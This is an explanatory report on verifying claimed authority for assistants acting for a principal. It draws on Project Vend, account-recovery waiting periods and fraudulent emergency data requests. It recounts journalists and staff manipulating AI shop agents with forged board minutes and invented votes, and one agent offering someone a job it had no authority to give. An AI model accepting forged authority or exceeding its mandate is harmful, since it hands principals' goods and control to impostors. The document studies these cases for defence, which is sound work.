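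The second version ran on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and could place orders of up to $80 on its own. A separate agent, Seymour Cash, supervised it as chief executive. For a while Claudius refused to lower its prices. Then Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, produced a PDF that described the business as a Delaware public-benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose). Its mission supposedly included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's staff. She also produced board minutes that named people in the Slack channel as board members. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's "approval authorities" and all for-profit sales.

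Claudius told Seymour that Long had posted what appeared to be fabricated minutes, and called them a "fraud attempt to usurp your authority as CEO." Seymour replied that Long had to get one of four named people to confirm the meeting, and that if she couldn't, Claudius should publicly call the minutes fabricated. Seymour said it would remain in charge until someone proved otherwise. After more discussion between the two agents, Seymour accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again. The Journal doesn't report that any of the four confirmed the meeting, or why Seymour changed its answer.

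Seymour's test was weak even before the agents abandoned it. It relied on Long to produce the witnesses, so it wasn't an out-of-band check. The four names also seem to have come from the minutes, in which case the only evidence that these people were directors was the document they were supposed to confirm. One was a "Rob", presumably the Rob Barry who had already invented a rule to get free snacks. If he had vouched for the meeting, Seymour would have learned only that two journalists were taking part in the prank. Andon Labs and Anthropic had given Seymour its role, and either could have confirmed whether the business had a board.

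### How the two companies explain it

Both companies suggested that Claudius's context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, had filled up. A model can lose track of its original instructions as conversations pile up, which could explain why a correct suspicion didn't last. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the experiment, told the Journal that the model also had fewer guardrails than the models Anthropic offers its customers.

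Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company's account of its vending machines, adds that the company had not trained a model for shopkeeping or built in new defences against manipulation. The company suspects that training the agents to be helpful caused many of their problems by making them act like a friend who wants to be nice. All these explanations are plausible, but neither company reports repeating the trial with an emptier context window or the usual guardrails, so it is hard to say how much each mattered.

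Seymour was also a poor second opinion. According to Anthropic, it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. In Anthropic's offices, Seymour approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, suggested on the podcast Latent Space that this may have happened because, when the two agents talked for hours, their context filled up with each other's messages instead of outside information, and they drifted back towards being obliging assistants.

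As far as the published messages show, Seymour learned about the minutes only from Claudius. A supervisor in that position has no independent evidence about its own removal and can't get any by talking further with its subordinate. The supervisor's agreement therefore adds little, as when guardians repeat one another's mistakes.

A larger context window or stricter guardrails might have kept both agents suspicious for longer. But they still wouldn't have known whether the board existed, and an agent that distrusts board minutes without checking them will reject genuine ones too.

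### The vote that produced a chief executive

Claudius accepted a false chief executive in Anthropic's office before Seymour took up the post. Andon Labs had asked Claudius to let the staff vote on a name for its new supervisor. According to Anthropic, someone called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague then claimed that their whole part of the organisation had voted for that name, and Claudius believed this without evidence. When the colleague proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to take back control and give it to Seymour.

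Petersson remembers it a little differently. He recalls that a man persuaded Claudius that the vote was to choose the chief executive, got his friends to vote for him, and resigned the next day. Petersson also recalls that someone else convinced Claudius that Apple's Tim Cook had agreed to count every Apple employee as a supporter of one name, which then received 164,000 votes.

Claudius could have caught the invented votes by asking each voter, or by counting only votes people cast themselves in the channel. But even an honest count wouldn't have made Mihir chief executive, because the vote was meant to choose a name and the staff had no power to fill the post. Similarly, the four journalists could not have suspended Seymour even if they had really met. An agent therefore has to check both that the vote or meeting took place and that the people involved had the power to decide the matter.

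Claudius also tried to hand out authority it didn't have. When a staff member reported thefts from the fridge, it began negotiating an hourly wage to hire that person as its security officer. It backed off when a colleague pointed out it wasn't authorised to employ anyone. If a claimant says somebody appointed him, the assistant has to check whether that person had the authority to do so.

### Why a convincing document is weak evidence

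The agents in the newsroom were judging whether the minutes looked right, when they needed to know whether a board had issued them. A language model can produce a letterhead, formal wording and a signature block in seconds, so a forged document can look as good as a genuine one.

People made this mistake long before they had such tools. *Kremen v. Network Solutions, Inc.* (Kozinski, 2003), a US appeals court opinion, describes how Gary Kremen lost the web address sex.com. He had registered it in 1994 to his business, Online Classifieds, and listed himself as the contact. Stephen Cohen, a con man recently out of prison, sent the registrar, Network Solutions, a letter that appeared to come from Kremen's company. According to the letter, the company had dismissed Kremen, its board had decided to let Cohen have the address, and it was writing through Cohen because it had no direct internet connection.

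Network Solutions transferred the address without trying to contact Kremen. When he got in touch later, it told him it was too late to undo the transfer. The letter named Kremen's housemate as company president, and Cohen had misspelled her name in the signature. A careful reader might have noticed the misspelling, but checking for such errors would not catch a forger who spelled the name correctly.

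Kremen was the obvious person to ask, but the letter gave the registrar a reason not to. If he really had been dismissed, he might have objected out of spite, so his answer alone wouldn't have settled the matter. But an objection would have shown that the company's ownership of the address was in dispute, and Network Solutions could have left the registration unchanged until the company's other officers or a court had answered.

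A court later ordered Cohen to return the address and pay $65 million, but he moved large sums abroad and Kremen had little success collecting. In 2003 the appeals court ruled that Kremen could try to recover his losses from the registrar, as the Los Angeles Times' *VeriSign Faces Suit Over Stolen Sex Site* reported.

In a more recent test, described in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026), about 25 Fortune journalists tried to trick Vendo, another Andon Labs agent. One used Claude to write a fake letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and presented a request as officially approved. Vendo refused, which is encouraging, but the article doesn't give the reason. Since the journalists had also been asking for firearms and marijuana, Vendo may have objected to the goods without checking who wrote the letter. Such checks matter more now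 that Andon Labs has given an agent called Luna a San Francisco shop, $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

### Tracing the authority to its source

An assistant that receives a document claiming new authority can take four steps:

1. **Find the rule that would create the authority.** This may be a row in the principal's list, a company's articles or a law. If the claimant can't name a rule and the assistant can't find one, it should decline.
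2. **Compare the claim with a record made before the request.** The record might be the principal's instructions, a saved list of directors or a public register.
3. **Ask the issuer.** The assistant should find the contact details itself, then ask whether the issuer produced this document, whether it is still in force and what it allows.
4. **If the claim would remove an overseer, ask that overseer's principal.** An overseer is anyone who can refuse or stop what the agent is about to do.

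According to the Journal, Claudius was instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products. Its instructions don't seem to have mentioned a board, so the first step would have cast doubt on the minutes. For the second step, Claudius could search the web, and Delaware lets anyone look up a company by name. Finding the company there would have shown that it existed, but not who sat on its board. At the third step, the only known way to reach this "board" was through the people named in the minutes. That left the fourth step, messaging Andon Labs or Anthropic.

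Anthropic found that one of its most effective changes was making Claudius double-check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. This gives some indirect support for using a fixed procedure, but Anthropic doesn't describe a similar one for claims about authority.

The fourth step is harder for the traveller's assistant. A stranger might write that the husband is under investigation for fraud, that he may no longer act for his wife, and that the stranger is replacing him. Only the traveller can remove her husband from the list, and she is unreachable. If the assistant suspended him on a stranger's word, anyone could disable the fallback chain by accusing each person in turn. The assistant should leave the list as it is and ask the solicitor, through the recorded number, whether a court has stepped in. Even if the accusation is true, the £2,000 limit caps what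 the husband can spend in the meantime.

Showing that the husband should be removed also doesn't show that the stranger should replace him. Even if the husband is a fraudster, the solicitor, not the stranger, is next in the chain. Long's minutes similarly combined Seymour's suspension with an order to stop charging, but evidence that Seymour had lost its powers would not have shown that the journalists had gained them.

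### Three documents an assistant may receive

The table applies the procedure to three common documents. It follows practice in England and Wales, where the traveller is assumed to live. Other countries have different rules and registers.

| Document | Rule behind it | Earlier record | Who can confirm it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The company's articles | Saved list of directors; the public company register | The company secretary and a director who gains nothing from it | Whether the board had the power to decide this |
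| Court order | The law that gives the court its powers | The court's case file | The court office | Whether it covers this action |
| Death certificate | The law on registering deaths | The register of deaths | The registrar | Who now has authority |

A board resolution can be genuine and still exceed the board's powers, for example if the articles reserve the decision for shareholders. The public register can lag behind a recent change, so a new director's absence from it is a reason to ask the company, not proof of fraud. The assistant should ask someone who was already on the saved list, because a "new company secretary" whose appointment appears in the same resolution can't confirm it.

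A court order can override the principal's own list, so the assistant can't dismiss the sender just because he isn't on it. It should look up the court's phone number, quote the case number and ask whom the order appoints and for what. A court may appoint one person to manage somebody's money and another to decide about her care, and the second has no power over her bank account. Criminals have also forged police requests, so the assistant should call even if the order has an official letterhead. If court staff won't deal with an AI agent, the solicitor can make the enquiry.

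Even a genuine death certificate gives nobody authority. In England and Wales anyone can order a copy, so having one doesn't show that the sender knew the traveller. An agent's authority generally ends when the principal dies, so if the husband sends a genuine certificate, he can no longer rely on his row in the list. The executor named in the traveller's will takes over her affairs, and a court document called a grant of probate confirms the executor's position. The assistant should stop making new payments, ask the solicitor who the executor is, and check the grant with the probate registry. The assistant should keep trying to reach the traveller until the registrar confirms the death, since the certificate may be forged.

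An issuer may take days to reply, for example if a court office is closed for the weekend or the registrar is abroad. Until the reply arrives, the assistant should treat the claim as unproved but not accuse the sender of forgery. Banks sometimes turn away people who hold valid powers of attorney, and an assistant that treats every unconfirmed document as a fake would likewise turn away genuine substitutes.

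## Notifying the principal, waiting and allowing a veto

Suppose the husband has passed a callback, and his row covers the £600 he wants sent to the landlord. The assistant may still have spoken to someone holding a stolen phone. Before paying, it can tell the traveller what it is about to do and give her time to object. An impostor then also has to keep her from seeing the notice or answering it.

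### From the claim to the payment

The procedure has five steps:

1. **Log the claim.** The assistant records who asked for what, when, and from which account.
2. **Notify the principal.** It writes to every address, number and app she had on record before the claim arrived, including any that someone has recently removed.
3. **Start the clock.** The waiting period begins once the last notice has gone out.
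4. **Cancel on a valid objection.** An objection is valid if it comes through a channel on record, or from someone to whom the principal gave the power to object.
5. **Begin limited authority.** If nobody objects, the husband may order the payments in his row and nothing more. The traveller can still end his authority later, but that won't bring back a payment that has already gone.

The notice should let her decide at a glance. Anonymous (2024), a user of a Microsoft forum, posted two notices about an attempt to take over an account. The first, on 30 May, warned that somebody had started replacing all the contact details Microsoft used to verify the owner. The second, two weeks later, gave the new address and the exact minute on 29 June when the change would take effect. It also had separate links for owners who had and hadn't made the request. A fraudster can copy such an email and change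 where the links lead, so the traveller's assistant could instead accept the single word "stop" as a reply.

The husband's row already requires a day without an answer from her. That day can also serve as the waiting period if the assistant's first message to her stated his request and the deadline, as Timkovich proposed for PyPI's first message to a missing owner.

### How long real systems wait

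Existing waiting periods range from an hour to a year and a half. The table compares seven systems. The first five rows are based on *Add & Manage Trusted Emergency Contacts*, from Bitwarden, which makes a password manager; *Personal repository access and collaboration*, from GitHub, where programmers store code; Google's *About Inactive Account Manager*; Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone*; and Microsoft's *What does "Scheduled for removal" mean?*. The sixth is based on a help page from Safe, which makes cryptocurrency wallets that several people can control together.

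The last row concerns the lasting power of attorney (LPA), a document in which someone in England and Wales (the donor) appoints attorneys to make decisions for her. The donor or the attorneys have to register it with the Public Guardian, a public official, under the *Lasting Powers of Attorney, Enduring Powers of Attorney and Public Guardian Regulations* (2007).

| System | What starts the clock | Wait | What stops it | What follows otherwise |
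|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitwarden emergency access | A named contact asks for access | The owner's choice, at least one day | The owner rejects the request | The contact can read the vault of passwords or take it over, as the owner chose |
| GitHub successor | The successor presents proof of death | 7 days after a death certificate, 21 after an obituary | No veto described | The successor can archive or transfer public code but can't log in |
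| Google Inactive Account Manager | The owner stops using the account | The owner's choice, 3 to 18 months | The owner uses the account or turns the plan off | Up to ten contacts can download the data the owner chose |
| Apple Stolen Device Protection | Someone away from the owner's usual places tries to change a critical setting | One hour | The owner marks the phone as lost | The change needs a second face or fingerprint scan |
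| Microsoft account | Someone removes a way of verifying sign-ins | 30 days | The owner selects "Cancel removal" | The old method stops working |
| Safe wallet recovery | A person appointed for the purpose proposes a recovery | 28 days by default; the options include 7, 14 and 56 | A current signer rejects it | The recovery can go ahead |
| LPA registration | The Public Guardian sends notice of the application | 4 weeks from the latest notice | The donor objects within 3 weeks | The Public Guardian registers the LPA |

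GitHub sensibly asks for a longer wait when the evidence is weaker, since an obituary is easier to fake than a death certificate and may describe someone else with the same name. Under its policy on deceased users, staff may also ask for photo identification and proof of authority. Neither page mentions notifying the account holder. If GitHub sends no notice, the extra two weeks help a living owner only if she hears about the claim some other way.

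A claimant can't start the waiting period in Google's Inactive Account Manager, because it runs from the owner's last activity. Google looks at sign-ins, use of Gmail and signals from Android phones, so an owner who keeps using her account as usual stops the process without having to read anything. Google also alerts her before it shares any data, according to its *Set up your Inactive Account Manager*. The minimum wait is three months, according to the Digital Death Directory, a University of Manitoba guide, and the maximum is 18 months, according to Google's *Updating our inactive account policies*. Even three months is far too long for a traveller whose rent is due next week.

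Apple's delay can be as short as an hour because a thief who knows the passcode still needs the owner's face or fingerprint, both before and after the wait. The owner also doesn't need a notice to know that her phone is missing, so she can use the hour to reach another device and mark the phone as lost.

The English rules do the most to ensure that the principal understands the notice. If there seems to be good reason, the Public Guardian must have someone explain it to the donor in person, for example in simple language or with pictures. The donor's time to object ends a week before registration is due, so an objection sent on the last day can still arrive in time. The wait fell from six weeks to four in April 2013. The Ministry of Justice's *Transforming the Services of the Office of the Public Guardian* announced the change, which was meant to make registration quicker while keeping "adequate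 safeguards". The whole process still takes 8 to 10 weeks, according to the government's guide, *Register a lasting power of attorney*.

Recovery windows differ widely among wallets that do much the same job. Ethereum IPTF lists windows from 36 hours for the Argent wallet to 14 days for one made by Candide. (The review of key-recovery designs gave 48 hours for Argent, so the figure may depend on the version.) This spread suggests that designers set the windows largely by judgement.

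### What a longer wait buys

A simple model shows what the principal gets for each extra day. Suppose an impostor has made a claim and has captured all her notice channels with probability q, which means that he can block or intercept every notice. If he hasn't, she sees a notice after an average of m days, with the same chance of seeing it at every moment, and objects at once. The chance that she hasn't seen it after T days is then e^(−T/m), where e is about 2.718. The chance that nobody vetoes the false claim is

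q + (1 − q)e^(−T/m).

The first term covers the case in which he has captured everything, and waiting longer does not reduce it. The middle column of the table uses the illustrative values q = 0.05 and m = 2. The right-hand column adds a second set of channels for the traveller, such as the hotel desk and a colleague on the same trip, with the same values. If the two sets fail independently, the chance that both are silent is the square of the middle-column figure.

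| Waiting period | No veto, one set of channels | No veto, two independent sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 63% | 39% |
| 3 days | 26% | 7% |
| 7 days | 8% | 0.6% |
| 14 days | 5.1% | 0.26% |
| 30 days | 5.0% | 0.25% |

With one set of channels, extending the wait from 7 days to 30 reduces the risk by only 3 percentage points. With a second set, a wait of about three and a half days reduces the risk to 5 per cent. The second set helps less if one event, such as the theft of the principal's phone, can disable both.

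How well the wait protects her also depends on how quickly she notices. An audit of a later Argent wallet, Consensys Diligence's *Argent Account & Multisig for StarkNet* (2023), warned that the wallet's one-week window helps only owners who monitor the wallet and act in time. Candide tells developers to build in alerts, and Sequence, another wallet provider, emails the registered address throughout its 30-day delay. If alerts cut the average time to notice from two days to half a day, a two-day wait protects her as well as an eight-day wait did before.

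Microsoft's 30 days may therefore be reasonable, since many people rarely check their backup email address. If they check it every ten days on average, the chance of no veto is 52 per cent after a week and 10 per cent after a month. The model understates this chance for someone on a ten-day trek without a signal, who needs a waiting period longer than the trek.

### Notices that go to the attacker

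An impostor who changes the traveller's email address before making his claim will receive the notice himself. When someone replaces all the contact details on an account, Microsoft guards against this by restricting the account for 30 days and alerting the original phone numbers or email addresses (*What does “Security info change is still pending” mean?*).

A patient impostor can change the address and wait a few weeks before claiming. The assistant should therefore keep writing to replaced addresses for perhaps two months and delay any change to the contact list. Argent's *How to add a guardian* says that a new guardian becomes active only after 36 hours. Such a delay helps only if the old contacts hear about the change before it ends, because otherwise the impostor can just wait.

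An AI agent that runs the principal's mailbox may sort its own warning into a folder she never opens, and an intruder in the mailbox can delete the warning. At least one notice should go through a channel that neither the agent nor the intruder controls, such as a message the hotel hands to her.

### Claims that keep coming

The owner of a Bitwarden vault can reject a request for emergency access, but Bitwarden's *About Emergency Access* explains that the rejected contact can ask again unless the owner removes them as a contact. An impostor who has taken over a contact's account could therefore keep asking until the owner misses a notice.

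In the model, a single false claim with a seven-day wait has an 8 per cent chance of going unopposed. Over ten such claims, there is a 30 per cent chance that at least one goes unopposed, even if the principal reads the tenth notice as promptly as the first. If she has learned to ignore the alarms and her average delay doubles to four days, each new claim has about a 22 per cent chance of going unopposed.

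The assistant can block a claimant after two rejections until the principal reinstates him, but it should count only rejections of claims that passed the identity check. Otherwise an impostor could get the real husband blocked by making two hopeless claims in his name. The assistant can list claims that fail the check in one daily summary, so that a separate notice always means someone is close to getting authority.

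Competing claims raise a similar difficulty. *Guardians could prevent account recovery*, by the security auditor Zellic, discusses whether a new wallet recovery request should be able to replace one that is already waiting. Allowing replacement lets dishonest guardians displace an honest request, but forbidding it lets a dishonest request that arrives first keep its place. Zellic found no strong reason to prefer either rule.

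A recovery tool for the Polkadot blockchain ranks the claimants instead. In an example from docs.rs' *pallet recovery*, a family group has a 10-day delay and a lower-ranked group of friends has a 20-day delay. The friends start on day 6 and the family on day 15. The family gets access on day 25, and the friends, who were a day from finishing, get nothing. If the friends had finished first, the family could still have taken over from them. Ranking settles the conflict quickly, but in the impostor's favour if he has fooled the top group. If the traveller's assistant receives conflicting orders from the husband and the solicitor, it would do better to hold both orders and call each of them on the recorded number.

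### When the impostor casts the veto

A veto protects the principal only while she is the one who can use it. In *Account linked to hacker's email and can't be changed*, Lo (2026) asked Microsoft's forum in March for help with a newly recovered account. The hacker's email address was still linked to it, and Lo couldn't remove it for 30 days. Lo feared that the hacker would cancel the change and take the account back. An independent adviser on the forum agreed that this could happen and suggested that Lo then try again and hope the hacker didn't notice. The delay was meant to protect the old contact details, but the hacker had already replaced them.

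The same thing can happen if ordinary use of an account counts as a veto. Recovering an Apple account can take "several days or more", according to Apple's *If you forgot your password and can’t sign in*. Recovery stops automatically if the account is in use, according to guidance quoted on Apple's forum in *Can’t reset my Apple Account password on iPhone*. That should stop a stranger from recovering an account its owner uses every day, but a thief who keeps using a stolen phone might also block the owner from recovering the account.

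Wallet designers have to decide whether the current key alone is enough to veto a recovery. According to Candide's *Account Recovery*, whoever holds the key can cancel a recovery at any point in the delay. This lets an owner who still has her key stop dishonest guardians, but it also lets a thief who has stolen the key block her attempt to replace it. In an Argent wallet with three guardians, two guardians can start a recovery, and cancelling it takes either two guardians or the owner's key and one guardian. A thief with only the key can't cancel, but the owner also needs a guardian's help to stop a false recovery. If the wallet has only one guardian, the key is enough, and Argent acknowledges that a thief could use it to cancel the owner's recovery.

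The traveller's assistant can avoid some of this by requiring less proof for a pause than for a permanent cancellation. A text from her number saying "stop" should be enough to hold the £600, since a wrongful hold usually does less harm than a wrongful payment. But someone else may have her phone, so the assistant should speak to her through a second channel before striking her husband off the list. If an attacker may already be inside the account, as in Lo's case, the hold should also stop anyone from changing passwords, payees or contact details. Otherwise the attacker can carry on while the owner waits.

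### When she really cannot answer

If the traveller is in a coma, she won't veto anything however long the assistant waits, and an impostor who knows this doesn't have to capture any channel. The delay may still help if she wakes up or somebody else finds out, so somebody else needs to receive the notice and have the power to act on it.

LPA donors can name "people to notify", who get three weeks to raise concerns. According to the Law Society's *Powers of Attorney Act 2023*, the Act is meant to widen the group who may object. The traveller's list could let the sister and the solicitor each pause a claim by the husband. If each has an 80 per cent chance of spotting a false claim within a week, independently of the other, there is a 4 per cent chance that both will miss it.

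A relative with a grudge could use the same power to block every genuine claim. The English rules deal with this by giving the donor's objection more weight than anyone else's. If she objects, the Public Guardian can't register the LPA. An attorney or a person to notify has to give a ground from a fixed list, such as bankruptcy, and the Public Guardian decides whether they have established it. Other objections go to a court, again within three weeks. The assistant can't hold a hearing, but it can let the sister pause the payment for two days and ask her for a reason it can check, such as "I spoke to her this morning, and here is the number".

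### Setting the wait by what is at stake

A longer wait is worthwhile as long as each extra day prevents more loss from impostors than it costs genuine substitutes. Suppose a fraction f of the claims that reach this stage are false, a successful false claim causes a loss L, and each day of delay costs a genuine substitute an amount c. The expected cost per claim is

fL[q + (1 − q)e^(−T/m)] + (1 − f)cT.

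This is lowest when T = m × ln[fL(1 − q) / ((1 − f)cm)], where ln is the natural logarithm. If the result is negative, the best wait is zero. With q = 0.05 and m = 2 as before, and invented values of 5 per cent for f and £5 a day for c, the formula simplifies to T = 2 × ln(L/£200). The best wait is then zero for a loss of £200, and each tenfold increase in the loss adds 4.6 days, giving 4.6 days for £2,000 and 9.2 days for £20,000.

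L is the loss that remains after the principal has undone what she can, so a large payment may need less delay than a small one if it is easier to undo. If a false claimant sends £600 to the traveller's real landlord, she can ask for it back or count it towards next month's rent. If he sends it to a new account, he may have withdrawn the money by the evening.

Access is harder to value in money. Bitwarden's *Request & Grant Emergency Access* says that an owner can withdraw a contact's permission to view her vault. But the contact may have copied her passwords by then, so she has to change those too. If he took over the vault, she needs the new master password he created to get back in. The other systems also transfer very different amounts of power when the owner doesn't respond. A GitHub successor can never log in to the owner's account. In Optimism's *Safer Safes*, a backup owner can start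 a challenge to check whether a shared wallet is still active, and gains control of the whole wallet if nobody cancels the challenge in time.

A principal could start with the following example waiting periods, which apply only if the claimant has passed the earlier checks and the list allows the action.

| Action | What undoing it would take | Wait after the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Moving an appointment | One email | None, but tell her |
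| £600 to her usual landlord | A refund from someone she knows | One day |
| £2,000 to a new payee | Help from the bank, which may come too late | Five days |
| Reading her mailbox | Nothing works, because the reader may have kept copies | Ten days |
| Replacing the phone number on record | Regaining accounts she may be locked out of | Two weeks, while the old number still works |
| Selling her home or deleting her only copies of files | Probably impossible | No wait is long enough; require a court order or her own earlier written consent |

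The last row follows from the part of the formula that waiting can't reduce, which is the chance that an impostor has captured every channel. If that chance is 5 per cent, a false claim on a £300,000 house carries an expected loss of £15,000 even after a year without a veto.

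## Acting before the checks are finished

The waiting periods above assume that a day's delay costs a genuine substitute a few pounds, but some emergencies cannot wait that long. Police searching for a kidnapped child may need to know within minutes where a phone is, and spending two days confirming who they are would have the same effect as refusing. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, said that companies receive such requests "in real life-threatening emergencies every day", according to Malwarebytes' *Hackers fool major tech companies into handing over data of women* (2022). Kodex's *100,000 Strong* describes how Brazilian investigators got emergency data from the chat service Discord about a planned attack on a Lady Gaga concert in Rio de Janeiro. A slow answer could clearly have been dangerous, although Kodex sells the software that carried the request and its claim of 2.5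 million lives saved presumably counts the whole audience.

When a claimant asks an assistant to act, the assistant can take some steps at once and hold back others until it has finished checking.

### Sorting actions by what a mistake would cost

The most important questions are whether anyone can undo the action, whether it reveals information, and whether it gives the claimant something of value. The table applies these questions to the traveller's assistant.

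| Action | Can anyone undo it? | What it gives away | Who gains if the story is false | When to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the hotel or local police to check on her | No need to | Very little | Nobody | At once |
| Pause large payments from her account | Yes, in minutes | Nothing | Only someone who wants to obstruct her | At once, for one day |
| Tell a hospital about her allergies | No | Medical details | Nobody, if the hospital is real | After reaching the hospital through its public number |
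| Pay a hospital deposit | Usually, through a refund | Very little | Nobody directly | After the hospital confirms the bill, within a limit she set in advance |
| Tell the claimant where she is staying | No | Her location | The claimant | Only after the usual checks, and only if her instructions allow it |
| Send the claimant money | Rarely | Very little | The claimant | Never because of the emergency alone |

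Disclosing information deserves as much caution as sending money. In Global Security Mag's *Revolut tricked into handing over passports, financial data through fake gov't requests*, Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "You can reverse a wire. You can't un-leak a passport." He is right about passports, but Arup's loss shows that a wire can't always be reversed.

The assistant can pay the deposit only if the traveller allowed for it before leaving, because an emergency doesn't add anything to her list. For example, she could approve a payment of up to £1,000 to a hospital that has confirmed through its switchboard that it is treating her.

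### How sure the assistant needs to be

Let p be the probability that the claim is true. The benefit is what acting now saves if the claim is true, and the loss is the harm it does if the claim is false. Acting now is worthwhile if p × benefit exceeds (1 − p) × loss, which means p must be greater than loss ÷ (benefit + loss).

Suppose a stranger warns that a thief is about to empty the traveller's account. Freezing the account saves £10,000 if the warning is true and costs £200 in missed payments if it is false. Freezing is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the warning is true exceeds 200 ÷ 10,200, or about 2 per cent, so the assistant should freeze the account even if it thinks the stranger is probably lying.

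Now suppose the claimant wants £10,000 for an operation, and waiting for the checks would cost £1,000 in fees and rebooking. The threshold is 10,000 ÷ 11,000, or about 91 per cent. Paying now saves only £1,000, because the assistant can still pay after checking. A frightened relative is likely to count the whole value of the operation as the benefit of paying now, and a good pretext encourages that mistake.

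The assistant can often lower the threshold by changing the action. If it pays the hospital directly, and the hospital would refund all but £500 of a mistaken payment, the threshold falls to 500 ÷ 1,500, or 33 per cent. (All these amounts are illustrative.)

### Why p changes when attackers choose the story

The rule is easy to misuse if p comes from past cases. Suppose 950 of the last 1,000 pleas for hospital money were genuine. Then p is 95 per cent, above the threshold of 91 per cent, so an agent that follows the rule grants every plea. Fraudsters who notice will start telling hospital stories. False pleas only have to rise from 50 to 95 for the losses (95 × £10,000) to cancel out the gains (950 × £1,000). The fraudsters have no reason to stop there, since each success earns them £10,000.

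The agent's own policy therefore affects how often a story is true. A designer should estimate p as if every fraudster had read the rule, and give most weight to evidence that a fraudster can't easily produce, such as an answer from the hospital's switchboard. A cap on total emergency payments limits the damage if the estimate is still wrong. The freeze is less vulnerable because a fraudster who wants money usually gains nothing from a frozen account.

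### Emergency data requests

Companies that hold user data have already dealt with attackers who choose what story to tell them. These companies normally wait for legal papers such as a warrant before giving data to the police. But US law lets a company disclose data voluntarily if it believes in good faith that someone is in imminent danger of death or serious physical injury, as Apple explains in its report on government requests for the second half of 2025. The police ask for such a disclosure with an emergency data request.

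Meta's *Government Requests for User Data* describes the same exception and adds that the company might not tell users beforehand in an emergency, although it gives notice later in some cases. Advance notice could warn a kidnapper that police are looking for him. Without it, however, users cannot delay or block the disclosure, so the company's reviewer may be the only person who can stop an impostor.

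Criminals noticed this years ago. KrebsOnSecurity (2022), a security news site, quoted a seller offering a government email account for $150 to anyone who wanted to request data from companies such as Apple and Uber. Malwarebytes reported that some criminals who got data this way used it to pressure victims into making sexual images.

The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests*, a November 2024 notice to companies, warned that the trade in these requests was growing. One criminal claimed to control government email accounts from more than 25 countries, and another offered lessons for $100. Some senders wrote that a person would "suffer greatly or die" unless the company answered at once. PayPal refused a false request that cited a child-trafficking investigation, a case number and a legal code. Kodex's *Q1 2025 Threat Intelligence Report* noted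 a rise in false requests about child sexual abuse, which few reviewers would want to refuse.

The FBI advises reviewers to look for doctored logos and for laws that don't fit the country the request comes from. These checks will catch careless forgers. If reviewers become suspicious, the FBI recommends contacting the sender and the authority the request supposedly came from. Checking every request through a separate channel would be safer, because the best forgeries don't arouse suspicion.

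Jacobs's *Hackers are pretending to be cops* summarises a Wired investigation into a group that sells people's personal details. The group registered jaxsheriff.us, which resembles the Jacksonville sheriff's real address, jaxsheriff.org, and used the names of real officers. The internet provider Charter gave the group a customer's home address and phone numbers within minutes. The group also had a recording of an Amazon employee calling to confirm a request, which suggests the call reached the impostors. Amazon says it noticed irregularities and blocked them. A member claimed the group had made as many as 500 such requests, but nobody seems to have verified that number.

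In the most recent large case, the British bank Revolut confirmed in September 2026 that it had given customer data to someone writing from a government agency's real email domain. The attackers had created an account inside the agency's system, according to a Reuters report cited in ITPro's *Revolut hands over customer data after fake government request*, so the email passed the technical checks on its origin. Revolut handed over passport copies, selfies and full transaction histories, and many of the customers targeted seem to have been wealthy people in the cryptocurrency business.

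Martin (2026), in *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account*, calls the messages emergency data requests, but Revolut's published statement mentions only "fraudulent requests". It isn't clear what reason the senders gave, so urgency may not have persuaded the bank. Khaleej Times' *Revolut confirms sensitive customer data breach, falling for fake government requests* (2026) reports that Revolut also said its systems and customers' funds were unaffected, though that doesn't help customers whose passports were disclosed.

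### What the request figures show

Nobody publishes a reliable count of false emergency requests. The closest figures are these:

| Source and period | Emergency requests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, worldwide, July to December 2025 | 3,343 | Data provided in 79%; 258 (8%) rejected or challenged, with no data provided |
| Apple, United States, same period | 1,143 | Data provided in 75%; 115 (10%) rejected or challenged |
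| Apple, United Kingdom, same period | 1,009 | Data provided in 86%; 18 (2%) rejected or challenged |
| Kodex, 12 months to late 2024 | 1,597 | 485 (30%) failed a second round of verification |

The Kodex figures come from KrebsOnSecurity (2024). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* gives no outcomes for emergency requests, but puts them at 6 per cent of the 81,064 US requests Meta received in the first half of 2025, or roughly 4,900. Anthropic, a useful comparison for anyone running an AI service, reported no emergency requests in the second half of 2025.

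Apple's rejections don't measure fraud, because Apple also rejects requests that are unclear or don't describe a real emergency. Automattic's *Government information requests* describes an FBI request that Tumblr, the blogging site Automattic owns, turned down because the threat was not specific, active, imminent and serious. Apple may also have answered some false requests. A failed verification at Kodex doesn't prove fraud either, because a genuine officer may have filled in the form badly.

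Suppose, though, that 30 per cent of requests really were false, so that p was 70 per cent. A life is worth far more than a leaked address, but the choice is between answering now and answering after a phone call, so only the lives that would be lost to the delay count in favour of answering now. If the call takes 15 minutes, exposes every impostor, and proves fatal in only one genuine emergency in 100, skipping it saves an average of 0.007 lives per request (0.70 × 0.01). Skipping it is then worthwhile only if saving a life matters at least 43 times as much as preventing a false disclosure (0.30 ÷ 0.007).

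That may well be true when the police want the current location of a suicidal teenager's phone. It is much less likely to be true of a passport scan and years of bank statements, which rarely help find someone within 15 minutes. A company can therefore release the one urgent fact and hold the rest until it has made the call.

Some companies now receive requests through a portal that checks the officer first. Kodex says it checks whether the agency exists, whether the officer works there, and whether the request fits the pattern of earlier ones. The third check might catch an impostor who has taken over a real officer's account. But Miller-Osborn (2026) reports in *Cyber Intel Brief* that in March 2026 a criminal was offering access to Kodex's portal for $2,000 and a police email account for $1,000. The higher price may mean that portal access is harder to get, though one seller's prices are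 weak evidence.

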